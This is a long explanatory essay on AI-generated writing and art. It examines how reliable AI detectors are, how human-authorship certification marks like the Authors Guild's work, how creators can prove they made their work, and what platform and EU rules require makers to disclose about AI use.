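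A detector estimates how closely a text resembles AI writing. SmarterArticles describes a study, published in January 2026, in which Minerva Suvanto and colleagues compared how well people and simple programs recognize AI writing. They cut 12 detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers into 8,068 excerpts of about 100 words and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one. They showed 119 people pairs of excerpts, one original and one rewritten, and gave them 90 seconds to pick the AI version. People were right in 297 of 595 cases, or 49.9%. The best program, which looked only at individual words, reached 98.1%.

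The program worked largely because GPT-4.1 varied its vocabulary more than Christie and Sayers did. Where they wrote "said", it tended to put "remarked" or "responded". That difference is real, but it was found between two novelists of the last century and one AI model's rewrites of their work. A living author who is fond of "remarked" would look more like the AI. The 98.1% figure therefore doesn't show how often the program would misjudge new novels, which may contain text from a different model.

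Small error rates also add up over a book. An 80,000-word novel contains about 800 excerpts of that length, and a program that is wrong 1.9% of the time would misclassify about 15 of them, so a few highlighted paragraphs are weak evidence. Scattered errors are a much less likely explanation for a result such as *Shy Girl*'s 78%, although a detector that consistently misclassified an author's style could still produce a result like that.

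Commercial detectors do better than many of their critics assume. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested several in 2025 and found that Pangram's rates of false alarms and misses were both close to zero on longer passages. Writers have since adopted newer AI models, so those rates may no longer hold. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, argues that people who call detection unreliable usually haven't used the paid version of Pangram or tested more than a couple of thousand words. Pangram says it would rather miss AI text than flag human writing. Friedman wonders whether Pangram can keep up with authors who use AI throughout revision.

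Even an accurate detector can accuse many innocent people if few manuscripts contain AI text. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the manuscripts that do and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't. For 1,000 manuscripts, the results would be:

| Manuscripts with AI text | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged authors who used no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 10 | 34% |
| 200 | 190 | 8 | 4% |
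| 500 | 475 | 5 | 1% |

If the detector wrongly flagged only one manuscript in a thousand, the 34% would fall to about 5%. Nobody knows which row describes the novels that agents receive. Chakrabarty and colleagues' figure of 20% for self-published novels matches the middle row, but it also comes from a detector. If an editor tests only manuscripts that already seem odd, a larger share of them will probably contain AI text, so a flag will more often be right. But an editor who uses three detectors and acts if any one of them flags a manuscript will accuse more innocent authors. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of human manuscripts and their errors are unrelated, together they will wrongly flag about 3%.

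At best, a detector gives good reason to think that AI produced some of the words. It can't show who used the AI, which matters for Ballard, or whether the author broke an agreement. Friedman suggests that an editor who sees a worrying result should ask the writer how AI was involved. Markus Brinsa, in *A Publisher Has Lost Trust in Its Novelist Over AI*, wants publishers to explain what a technical finding establishes before it becomes a public verdict.

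### What suspicion costs people who used no AI

Writers who use no AI can still be suspected of using it, and they have nothing to disclose that would lower that risk. False accusations also weaken the incentive to avoid AI. If secret users have a 30% chance of being accused and everyone else has a 5% chance, a secret user who gives up AI lowers the risk by 25 percentage points instead of 30.

Accused writers have few ways to clear themselves. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and Friedman points out that an author who sued would face a bruising process of handing over documents. The literary scout Kelly Farber, in *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection*, calls what is happening "witch hunts" and wants agents to act together. Meanwhile, publishers are testing more. Penguin Random House has said openly that it uses detection software, and its Cornerstone division was reportedly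 the publisher that tested *Wild Horse Country*.

McKean thinks that 99.9% of agents won't run submissions through Pangram, because they have better things to do. But if she suspected that AI had written a submission, she would reject it, probably even if she thought the book was great. She sees no need to prove her suspicion, and expects another agent to take the book if it is both good and human. That may be a sensible use of an agent's time, but a writer she wrongly suspected would probably never learn why she said no, and so couldn't respond.

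## Can a claim of human authorship be made believable?

Writers who used no AI can try to prevent accusations by sending proof with their work. Their word alone isn't enough, since a liar can say the same. Proof works when being believed is worth the trouble of providing it honestly but not the trouble of faking it.

Suppose buyers will pay 100 extra for a picture they are sure a person painted. Filming herself as she works costs a painter 20, mostly in time. Faking such a film for a generated picture once cost 200. A painter therefore gained 80 by filming and a cheat would have lost 100, so only painters offered films and buyers were right to believe them. Then new software lets cheats fake the film for 5. They now gain 95, more than painters do, so the film no longer separates the two. Buyers who realise this stop paying extra, and once a film adds less than 20 to the price, painters have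 no reason to make one.

A penalty can restore the difference in cost. If buyers catch one cheat in four and each cheat caught pays a fine of 400, faking the film costs 105 on average instead of 5 and is no longer profitable. The best-known certification mark for books relies almost entirely on such a penalty.

### What the Human Authored mark certifies

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its Human Authored mark in January 2025. Publishers Weekly reported that at first only members could use it, and only for books with a single author. In March 2026 the Guild opened it to anyone whose book comes out in the United States, with a limit of ten titles a year unless the author gets special permission.

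The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* describes how authors register a title as human-written. Authors who aren't members create an account, verify their identity through an outside company called Veriff, and pay $10 per title. Members, whom the Guild verified when they joined, pay nothing. Every author then signs a licence for each title, promising that humans wrote all but a trivial amount of the text. They get a logo for the cover and a registration number that anyone can look up in a public database.

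Authors may use AI to correct the spelling and grammar of single words, compile the index or suggest a title, but not to rewrite whole sentences. An author who lies about this breaks the licence and infringes a trademark, and may also defraud consumers. According to *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, a post on Writer Beware, a site that warns authors about dubious services, the licence also lets the Guild require an author to tell distributors and customers that a book breaks the rules.

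The Authors Guild verifies the signer's identity and takes that person's word for how they wrote the book. It doesn't examine the book because it knows of no reliable test for AI text. Even people in the trade can miss this. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* says that authors submit their work for third-party verification, but the third party verifies only the author's identity. Writer Beware calls honour-system marks "deceptive by their very nature" because most of the public will make the same mistake.

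Honest and dishonest authors face the same fee and identity check, so neither distinguishes them. The limit of ten titles reduces what a mass producer of AI books can gain, but only the penalty costs cheats more. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, puts the possible liability at hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the mark brought a cheat $1,000 in extra sales and the penalty were $200,000, cheating would lose money on average once the chance of punishment passed 0.5%.

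The mark may not meet even that low standard. Someone has to suspect the book, establish that AI wrote part of it and then pay to enforce the licence. Replying to Friedman in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, Rasenberger puts the cost of a lawsuit at six figures or more and acknowledges that the Guild has no fund for litigation. The Guild is unlikely to sue an author who has sold 300 copies, but it could still ask shops to take the book down, which costs far less.

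The Guild argues that all of publishing relies on promises like this one, since authors routinely guarantee to publishers that their work is original and nobody checks first. But a publisher that discovers it was misled can cancel the contract and ask for its money back, while a reader who paid $18 for a paperback can do very little. Penguin Random House's use of detection software also suggests that publishers are less satisfied with such promises than they used to be.

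Friedman worries less about scammers than about ordinary authors who aren't fully truthful or think their own use of AI doesn't count. Based on conversations with small presses, she guesses that a quarter to a half of books, particularly non-fiction, now contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. Rasenberger answers that most authors are honest and afraid of being sued. But some honest authors may not know whether AI was used on their book. One of Friedman's readers asks how anyone could say, after years of work on a manuscript, whether an early editor used AI or whether a chatbot once fixed a paragraph.

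Supporters of these schemes find the demand for proof excessive. Degen (2026), who helped to launch the Canadian version, complains in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* that critics focus on absolute proof. The essay is subtitled "Look for the union label", and if the mark is a way for writers to show which side they are on, it doesn't need a way of catching cheats. If the mark is meant as evidence, it does need one, but an imperfect one is enough as long as cheats lose more than they gain.

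### One name, several rules

The Authors Guild has also changed what authors promise under its Human Authored certification. Its March 2026 announcement allowed AI for "researching, brainstorming, outlining, or any purposes other than generating text". After authors objected, the Guild accepted in its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* that people could read those words as covering detailed outlines that replace human creativity, and it removed "brainstorming" and "outlining" from the definition.

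The Authors Guild then tightened its guidance further. In an earlier version of the FAQ, it accepted both uses as long as they were "merely preparatory" and no AI text ended up in the book. It now accepts them "only at a very high level" and says that having AI develop characters and plot falls outside the spirit of the scheme, even if the author writes every sentence.

Sister organisations in Britain and Canada run schemes under the same name. Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, a law firm's note, describes the one that the Society of Authors started in Britain in March 2026. Authors there sign a declaration too, and readers can search a database. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a similar scheme, launched in November 2026, in which the author makes a legal declaration based on their own knowledge of how they worked. Their rules on AI differ from the Guild's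 current ones:

| Scheme | AI for brainstorming | AI for outlining |
|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild, January 2025 | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| Authors Guild, March 2026 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Authors Guild, earlier FAQ | Allowed if "merely preparatory" | Allowed if "merely preparatory" |
| Authors Guild, current FAQ | "Only at a very high level" | "Only at a very high level" |
| Society of Authors | Allowed | Not mentioned |
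| Writers' Union of Canada | Allowed | Allowed |

In early March 2026, a novelist who had a chatbot devise the plot but wrote all the prose could have honestly signed the Guild's licence. Under the current FAQ, the same book would go against the spirit of the scheme, though it still seems to fit the formal definition, which concerns only the text. Authors don't have to renew a certification, so books certified under the old and new rules can have the same words on their covers, and readers can't tell from the logo whether a person thought of the story.

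The illustrator couldn't use any of these marks for her fox. The British scheme covers only text so far, although Dillon (2026), in *Human Authored*, reports that the Society hopes to extend it to illustrated works. By September 2026, more than 1,400 member authors had registered over 2,000 books with it. In Canada, picture books are eligible, but the author's declaration applies only to the words, so the mark could appear on a book whose pictures nobody has vouched for.

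### Marks that involve some checking

Other organisations look at more than a signature. Books by People, a British start-up, certifies titles for publishers that join as members. It interviews each publisher and then examines each book's manuscript history and rights agreements, according to *Lanserer merkeordning for KI-fri litteratur*, a news item in Norway's Teknisk Ukeblad. The company's own web page, *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World*, also lists accounts of how the author created the work and something it calls signature analysis.

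*買書還要驗明正身？* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news agency 中央社, says that five publishers had joined by October and that the first marked books were due by the end of the year. Britain's Intellectual Property Office has registered the mark and approved its regulations, but it doesn't inspect the books. The start-up describes its review as short and quick, which keeps the burden low for honest authors. The burden may be low for cheats too, since the reviewers mostly examine material supplied by the author's side.

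Verify My Writing runs a manuscript through Pangram, an AI detector, and offers a seal if the "human score" is at least 95 out of 100. According to Writer Beware, the scan costs up to $90 and the certificates cost $10. Everyone pays the same prices, but honest authors should usually pass the first time, while someone with a generated novel may have to rewrite it and pay again until it passes. How well the seal separates the two depends on how much rewriting a generated novel needs and how often Pangram fails human authors.

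The designer Damon Freeman's plan for Authortegrity matches the separating condition almost exactly. He told Writer Beware that the process should be too onerous for someone who generates books with AI to bother with, but easy enough for a regular author. It would combine detection software with identity checks, vouching by peers, early drafts where necessary, and the author's record, including any books published before 2022. He thought a fee might also deter many people who generate books with AI.

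This kind of hassle deters people who gain a little from each of many books, but a week of paperwork is trivial to someone with a single manuscript that might sell for $2 million. An author's record of earlier books is harder to fake, because nobody can go back and publish a novel in 2015, but beginners don't have one, and it isn't direct evidence about the new book.

Freeman also had to decide what counted as human-authored, and provisionally allowed AI to write up to half of a book, or 40,000 words of an 80,000-word novel. That limit might be enough to exclude books that no person wrote, his main concern, but many readers would feel cheated if they learned what the certificate meant. Authortegrity opened for sign-ups in October 2024, and by January 2026 it was on hold until further notice.

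### Drafts and edit histories

Without a certifier, a writer can show their drafts. Drafts show that the text went through stages, and a word processor's version history also shows when each change was made. Producing them takes no extra work if the writer saved them anyway, but sharing them can expose confidential interviews, real names and pages the writer would rather keep private. Honest writers who delete their drafts as they go can't provide this evidence.

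Faking a few drafts has become easy, because someone with a finished chapter can ask a language model for three worse versions of it. A detailed edit history takes more work to fake. The simplest way is to retype a generated novel. At 40 words a minute, 80,000 words take about 33 hours, plus some time to add false starts and revisions. That is far less time than it takes to write a novel. The extra work might deter someone who publishes a book every week, unless they have a program to do the typing, but not someone hoping for a large advance.

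A developer who commented on Friedman's article has built a tool that records the writing process. He said that every writer he spoke to planned to rely on drafts to prove authorship, and that revisions are just as easy to fake as finished text. His tool logs patterns of work and stores only a coded fingerprint of the words, which protects the writer's privacy better than handing over drafts. It has to run from the first word, so it can't help with a book that is already written. It would also still record typing if a person copied text from a second screen.

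Drafts are therefore a poor answer to the accusations, which mostly concern finished books with a lot of money behind them. Falade and Mertens both offered drafts, and people still doubted them.

### The cover that Tor withdrew

Visual artists can offer their project files, the layered working files from which they export the finished image, and publishers have started to want them. In November 2026 Tor Publishing Group withdrew the cover of *This Crown Will Not Rule Me*, a novel by the writers who publish as Ilona Andrews, after learning that the cover artist had used generative AI. *Generative AI on This Crown's Cover* (Andrews, 2026) reprints Tor's apology and gives the novelists' account.

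The authors' agreement with Tor had a no-AI clause, as did Tor's agreements with artists. The art department had also received a sketch that looked like a typical cover sketch, and neither Tor nor the authors saw any reason to worry. Readers raised concerns after the cover appeared online, and the authors particularly thanked two artists for their comments on Instagram. The authors then asked Tor for proof that a person had made the picture. Tor did not explain in its statement how it established that AI was involved.

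A preliminary sketch used to be good proof of authorship. Painters usually made one anyway, so providing it took almost no extra work, while a person who couldn't draw would have struggled to produce one. Now someone can generate the sketch with AI as easily as the painting. When the authors commission art, they also watch whether the artist can make revisions. This is a better test because the artist can't prepare for a request they haven't heard, but image generators can also edit pictures on request.

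The authors now intend to ask for project files for all the work they commission. A genuine file for the fox might contain separate layers for the pencil lines, the flat colours and the shadows, with corrections that make sense only if someone was working things out. Forgers can imitate this: eraser artists build false rough layers on top of a finished picture, and someone with more patience could paint over a generated image layer by layer. But a forged file has to match the final work in every detail, and guitarists caught out the file behind D'Addario's demonstration because it did not.

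Someone who knows how to read the file also has to examine it properly, or it won't deter anyone. The authors say they lack that expertise, and Tor's art department, which presumably has plenty, still missed the problem. Handing over the file also exposes the artist's working methods and gives the client a version that is easy to alter, so some illustrators charge extra for layered files.

The authors call the new checks insulting to artists but see no alternative. They could once vet the painter, but now they "have to vet every individual painting." This makes proof much more expensive, because a good reputation no longer spares the illustrator from documenting each picture. If documenting one picture costs her 20, a portfolio of thirty costs 600.

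### Raw footage and live tests

Unedited video of someone at work is better evidence of human authorship than a file, because it connects the work to a particular person. The maker needs only a phone and somewhere to put it, but has to let strangers see their home, and some people work badly on camera. Generated video has made this evidence easier to fake, and faking it will probably keep getting easier.

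Length still helps a little, because a cheat who fakes a 20-hour recording has to keep details like the pencil, window and mug consistent throughout. Instead of watching it all, the publisher could ask for five minutes chosen at random. The illustrator would need the whole recording to answer, because they couldn't know in advance which five minutes the publisher would pick.

A supervised test is the best way to tell people who can draw from people who can't. The publisher picks the subject on the day, say the fox seen from behind in the rain, and watches the illustrator draw it. The publisher's choice matters because anybody can learn to draw one fox by heart. Someone who can't draw would need years of practice to pass. An afternoon's test might cost the illustrator £100 in lost work, which is reasonable if the book pays £5,000.

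A test like this shows that she can draw, but not that she drew the pictures in her portfolio. A publisher commissioning new drawings mainly needs to know whether she can draw. A collector who wants this particular fox drawing because she made it learns much less. The test helps novelists even less, because an hour of supervised writing is weak evidence about who wrote a book that took three years, and many good novelists would write a poor page under those conditions.

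Live tests also exclude people. An illustrator who lives far from the publisher, looks after small children or has a condition that makes drawing slow may be unable to take one, even if she is as good as her rivals. Musicians who compose in a studio have similar difficulty performing on stage. A publisher can reduce the problem by paying illustrators for their time or watching them draw over a video call, although this makes cheating easier.

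### Signed records of origin

Content Credentials are records of origin that travel with a file and follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When someone takes a photograph or exports a picture, the camera or program records how it made the file and any edits it has tracked. It then calculates a short fingerprint of the contents and signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the picture without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches.

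A valid signature shows which device or program issued the record and that nobody has altered the file since. Forging the signature would mean stealing the key or breaking into the hardware, which is difficult, but there are much easier ways to cheat. Someone can print an AI-generated picture of a fox and photograph the print, and the camera will correctly record that it took a photograph. Someone can also trace a generated image by hand in a drawing program, which will accurately log the strokes.

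A signed record of how someone made a picture is easy to lose. A screenshot of the picture doesn't include the record, so a missing record is weak evidence of how the picture was made. Makers need software or cameras that support the standard for these records, and depending on the settings, the record may reveal their name or when and where they worked. An illustrator who draws in pencil has no file to sign until she scans the drawing.

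Some people want signatures to show who is accountable for content. *Article 50 Needs a Verifiable “Who”* (2026), a post on a European Commission forum, proposes that a real person sign content with a key stored in their own device. The company that posted it sells such a system. The post treats AI-made content as entirely valid if an accountable person has signed it. This would help someone whose name appears under an invented quotation. It offers a reader who wants a novel by a human about as much as the Guild's identity check does, because it shows who stands behind the work but not how they made it. A cryptographer replying to the post suggests requiring a physical gesture, such as a fingerprint, with each signature. That would make it harder for a program to sign on its own, but a person could still sign something a machine wrote.

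### Do marks change what readers do?

Friedman wrote in March 2026 that no studies showed an increase in market value for certified books, and that publishers didn't seem eager to certify theirs. More than 3,000 authors had joined the Guild's scheme by that month, but sign-ups show demand only among writers, though Friedman's copyeditor, who reads a lot of fiction, told her she would value a reliable signal.

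The closest evidence comes from experiments with labels, and the results are mixed. In those experiments, researchers tell participants directly who made a work, whereas a shopper has to notice a logo no more than an inch across, guess what it stands for and decide whether to believe it. The gain from a logo may therefore be smaller than the experiments suggest. Even a small gain would cover the Guild's $10 fee, since an author who earns $2 a copy needs only five extra sales, compared with fifty for a $100 detection certificate.

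An online bookshop could test whether the mark increases sales by showing it to half of the visitors to a book's page, chosen at random. If 5% normally buy the book, the shop would need about 8,000 visitors in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 6%. It should also ask some of the visitors who see the mark what they think it guarantees. If most believe that the Guild has examined the manuscript, any increase in sales would partly reflect a misunderstanding and might disappear as people learned how the scheme works.

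Marks could also make readers doubt unmarked books. Friedman quotes an author who wonders whether shoppers will assume that AI wrote all of them. Suppose people wrote 80 of the 100 novels in a shop and no AI novel carries a mark. If 20 of the human novels are marked, 60 of the 80 unmarked novels are human, so the chance that an unmarked novel is human falls only from 80% to 75%. If 72 are marked, it falls to 29%. With a few thousand certified titles in the whole American market, the effect must be tiny today. If certification became normal, authors would feel obliged to join, and this would hurt those the rules shut out, who at present include British authors outside the Society and Canadians who write in pairs.

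## Should makers have to say how they used AI, and in how much detail?

A duty to disclose would require people who used AI to say so, whereas certification marks rely on people who didn't use it to identify themselves.

### What concealment costs other people

A collector who pays £500 for a picture of a fox because she thinks the illustrator painted it hasn't got what she paid for if a generator made it, even if she never finds out. A publisher negotiating a commission can ask whether the illustrator used AI, but someone buying a £15 print from a website probably won't, and may not realise there is anything to ask about. Most of the music listeners in Deezer's survey believed that their service had never recommended fully AI-generated songs. But this is a reason for disclosure only where buyers care who made the work, and the people who bought computer games for a minute's play mostly didn't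 care.

Another argument is that credit should follow contribution. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) point out in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* that people who work together usually name each other, and that medical journals have formal criteria for authorship. They also cite evidence of an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which writers are less likely to acknowledge help from AI than the same help from a person. People also use credit to judge what the named person can do, so leaving out AI can mislead them even though it doesn't wrong the software. An illustrator who accepts praise for a forest that AI painted gains a reputation she hasn't earned, just as she would if another person had painted it.

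Concealment also hurts competitors. Suppose one illustrator paints a fox in 20 hours and charges £400, while another generates one with AI in ten minutes, calls it hand-painted and charges £300. The painter would lose some customers to cheaper generated foxes even if everyone labelled them honestly, and that is ordinary competition. But she can fairly complain about losing customers who wanted a painted fox, would have paid £400 for it, and went to her rival because they thought the £300 one was painted too.

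### Why honest people might object

A duty to disclose AI use exposes honest people to a penalty that people who hide it escape. The penalty is fair when it reflects something the buyer has good reason to care about. A crash affects a car, so a seller who admits to one gets less for it, and few people think that excuses keeping quiet. But the office workers in Atlassian's study thought a colleague lazier when an identical email carried a note about AI. If the penalty comes from prejudice, a duty to disclose is unfair to the people who comply.

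Makers have rarely declared tools such as paintbrushes and spelling checkers. AI differs from these tools because audiences know roughly what they do, and they leave the admired part of the work to the maker. Similarly, news photographers accept adjustments to brightness but not the removal of a person from the frame.

Ghostwriting is a better precedent for silence, because a ghostwriter does the work that people admire. Politicians read out speeches that their staff wrote, and footballers publish memoirs that they may have written almost none of. Few people feel cheated, partly because they know about the practice and partly because they mainly want something other than writing skill from the named person. A speech, for example, commits the politician to a policy no matter who drafted it. But a student who pays someone to write an essay is cheating, because the essay is supposed to show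 what the student can do. The precedent therefore supports silence about AI where the audience expects help and wants the named person's commitment or story, but not where an illustrator's portfolio is supposed to show that she can draw.

### Lying, implying and not mentioning

An illustrator who writes "I painted this by hand" under an AI-generated picture is lying. If she instead posts the picture beside a photograph of her paint-stained fingers, she says nothing false but leads viewers to the same belief. If she posts it without comment, it is less clear whether she has told them anything about how she made it.

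The philosopher Paul Grice called what a speaker conveys without stating it an implicature. One of his tests is whether the speaker could take it back without contradicting herself. "Here is a fox, and a generator painted it" makes sense, but "I painted this fox, and a generator painted it" doesn't. By that test, a maker who shows the fox without a caption only implies that she painted it, so she isn't lying. The picture can still mislead, and a publisher who hires the wrong person because of it is no better off than if the maker had lied.

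Whether posting a work implies that you made it depends on what the setting is for. People visit an illustrator's portfolio to see what she can do, so a picture of a fox there implies that she drew it. The same picture above her recipe for leek soup implies very little about who drew it. These expectations also change. If most portfolios had AI backgrounds and publishers knew it, a forest background with no note on how it was made would no longer suggest that the illustrator could paint one.

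While expectations are changing, the two sides can disagree in good faith about what silence means, as freelancers and clients do over "minor" uses of AI. If the illustrator knows the publisher is about to hire her because of a false belief her page encouraged, it is reasonable to expect her to correct it. If the publisher asks her directly, an evasive answer is hard to tell from a lie.

### When do people think disclosure is necessary?

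In August 2025, Fang and colleagues asked 727 American adults this question about imaginary cases. Each person saw one case, as either the reader or the writer of a school application, a cover letter, a software tutorial, a history article, a science fiction story or a travel blog. The researchers told everyone that no rule explicitly banned AI.

The descriptions also varied in how the writer had used AI. Writers either steered it with a clear plan or let it take the lead, and either used its text with few changes or only for reference. The descriptions also varied in how much effort the writer had made and whether the writer could have produced something similar alone. Participants then answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary.

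When the writer had let the AI lead, writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of saying yes. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so if 80% of readers had said yes, about 45% of writers would have. When the writer had steered the AI, Fang and colleagues' estimates imply that writers' odds were only about 5% lower.

This table shows how each factor multiplied the odds of saying that disclosure was necessary, calculated from their results:

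| How the writer used AI | Readers | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| Steered it towards a clear plan | × 0.29 | × 1.36 |
| Used its text with few changes | × 2.56 | × 2.27 |
| Put in a lot of effort | × 0.95 | × 0.79 |
| Could have managed without it | × 0.47 | × 0.73 |

Readers saw much less need for disclosure when the writer had steered the AI. Fang and colleagues conclude that writers saw more need for it in those cases, but the increase is small enough to be due to chance. The evidence is clearer that readers most want disclosure when the AI took the lead, while writers see no more need for it then than in other cases. Fang and colleagues suggest that writers tend to credit themselves with a good result and so underestimate what the AI contributed.

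Effort made no clear difference, although people often judge the quality of a work by it. The type of text made no clear difference either, so participants didn't clearly demand more openness in a job application than in a travel blog. The last row of the table is less reliable than the others because the main text and the appendix conflict. According to the main text, people saw less need for disclosure when the writer could have done without AI, but the appendix attaches the labels "high" and "low" to the opposite descriptions. If participants read the versions in the appendix as labelled, the finding reverses.

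The participants in the study risked nothing by their answers, but a real writer who agrees that disclosure is necessary could lose a job by disclosing. The gap between what readers want and what writers do is therefore probably larger than the one in the study.

### Yes, 30% or "AI drafted, I revised"?

A duty to disclose also has to specify what people should say. Here is how three kinds of label would describe the illustrator's work:

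| What she had the AI do | Yes-or-no label | Percentage | Statement of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the spelling of her captions | AI used | 0% of the picture | "AI checked my spelling" |
| Paint the forest behind her fox | AI used | Perhaps 70% by area, but less if the fox counts for more | "AI painted the forest, I painted the fox" |
| Draft a picture that she paints over | AI used | Almost any figure | "AI drafted, I repainted" |
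| Generate the whole picture | AI used | 100% | "AI made this from my description" |

A yes-or-no label is easy to read but unfair to people who used AI lightly, because readers have to guess how much it did. In Sahebi and colleagues' experiment, JT lost 0.15 points of trust for an email that AI had helped to refine and 1.42 for one that AI had written alone. If readers who saw only "AI used" thought the two equally likely, JT would lose about 0.8 points even when AI had only helped to refine the email.

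The *Tomb Raider* remake had a similar problem. Its page on Steam, the largest computer game shop, carried an AI disclosure, although the finished content was supposedly "human-crafted". The commentary *'Tomb Raider' Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* questions why the label was there, since Steam's rules wouldn't have required it. A sentence explaining what the AI had done could have cleared up the confusion.

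Percentages of AI use look more precise than they are. Readers in Nakano and colleagues' study responded to them, but they could also see which sentences AI had supposedly affected, which a bare "30%" on a book cover can't show. The maker also has to decide what the percentage measures. A novelist who wrote every word of a plot devised by a chatbot could put 0%, while one who invented her own story but used AI to smooth every sentence might have to put 100%.

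Stating which tasks AI was used for avoids that problem and matches what people seem to care about, since Fang and colleagues' participants judged disclosure by how the writer had used AI. Such a statement can still be unclear. Fang and colleagues first describe their own use of AI by their four factors, with terms such as "low directness" that few outsiders would understand. They then say more plainly that they used Grammarly to check grammar and ChatGPT to smooth some sentences and format a table.

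About two-thirds of the readers in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* preferred the detailed disclosure, although it was the one that lowered their trust, and most of those who preferred one line wanted to be able to see more on request. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) adds that readers of a one-line label, who know that AI was involved but not how, may spend effort searching the text for signs of it. The detailed disclosures that journalists favour cover matters such as human oversight, editorial accountability and how to report mistakes. "AI drafted, I revised" is much shorter, and neither paper shows that it would have the same effect.

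Makers can give this much detail. According to We Love It's *AI Disclosures*, a small tracker of games on Steam, all but 6.3% of released games with a disclosure name a specific use of AI. About 66% mention flat images, 17% music and 14% code.

A short list of tasks, with more detail for those who want it, is therefore probably the fairest choice. The list should include who took the lead and how much of the AI's output was kept, because "I revised" could mean a month's work or minor punctuation changes. It still depends on the maker's word, so readers may doubt that it is complete.

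### What the rules require in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has imposed a duty to disclose since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply generative AI must mark its output in a way that software can detect. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

People and organisations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to tell the audience, and they can't rely on those hidden marks to do it. The duty covers deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that resemble real people, things, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. It also covers AI text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. Private use is exempt, but a person who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional. Fines can reach €15 million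 or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, including the facts, rather than just correct the spelling. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-written article without saying so if its editor has checked it in this way. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

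Article 50 mainly protects people from false beliefs about the world, not about a maker's skill. Under the guidelines, AI-generated fantasy novels fall outside the disclosure duty for text, but a self-published AI book about climate change falls inside it if nobody competent has reviewed it. Coral Hart's 370 romances would presumably need no label. Neither would the illustrator's fox, since nobody would mistake a painting in a picture book for a record of a real animal. A deepfake in an evidently artistic or fictional work must still be disclosed, but the maker can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

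Platforms have their own rules. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* set out the requirements for self-published books. Valve, which owns Steam, asks developers about AI in its *Content Survey*, and video makers must follow YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*.

| Rule | What people must disclose | What they needn't disclose | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 50 | Deepfakes, and AI text on matters of public interest | Text with human review and a responsible editor, most fiction, private use | Yes |
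| Amazon's book service | AI-generated text, images and translations, even after heavy editing | AI help with editing or ideas | No |
| Steam | AI-made art, sound, writing and translation that players encounter, and anything AI generates during play | Tools that only make development more efficient | Yes, on the game's page |
| YouTube | Realistic AI scenes, and AI music that is the main focus of a video | Scripts, thumbnails, minor edits, unrealistic scenes | Yes, on or near the video or in its description |

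Amazon's distinction depends on whether the author or the AI wrote the first draft. An author who rewrites most of an AI draft must report the book as AI-generated, but she needn't report anything if she writes the draft herself and has AI improve every sentence, even though that book may contain fewer of her own words. Amazon's page mentions only telling Amazon, and a software vendor's guide, Inkfluence AI's *Amazon KDP AI-Generated Content Policy 2026*, says that buyers don't see the answer. This spares honest authors the disclosure penalty but doesn't help readers who want to know whether AI was used.

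Steam makes the opposite choice, and games companies disagree about it. Valve's documentation lists code among what developers should describe, but PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* reports that in January 2026 Valve narrowed the form to content "consumed by players". PC Gamer's *Major industry survey* reports that almost half of the games workers surveyed disagreed with that change, and 88.4% thought Valve should force developers to declare generative AI. The head of Epic Games, which runs a rival shop, calls the disclosures a "Scarlet Letter" that makes it much harder for a game to succeed, as Koselke (2026) reports in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*.

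Since May 2026, YouTube has added a label itself when a creator doesn't disclose AI use and its software detects significant realistic AI content, according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. YouTube says that a label alone doesn't affect recommendations or earnings. Scripts are exempt, so a viewer who admires a video essay's argument won't learn from the label that AI wrote the script. The rule also doesn't cover a guitarist who speeds up a take with ordinary software.

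### Do people comply?

Academic publishing has had disclosure rules for several years, but few authors seem to follow them. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 70% of 5,114 journals had a policy on AI, usually one that required disclosure. Use of AI writing tools grew just as fast in those journals as in the rest. The researchers also searched the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found explicit disclosures in 76, about one in a thousand.

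The rate of compliance is presumably higher than that, because many of those authors would have had no AI use to disclose. But even if only one in ten had used AI, 76 disclosures from those 7,500 papers would be a rate of about 1%. Some authors may have told the editor privately, and others may not have known what to write. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a paper on tools for writing such statements, argues that publishers' policies overlook authors' worries about how a disclosure will make their use of AI look.

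Disclosure is much more common on Steam. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* gives these figures from the tracking site SteamDB:

| Year | New games | Games with an AI disclosure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% |
| 2026, to 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% |

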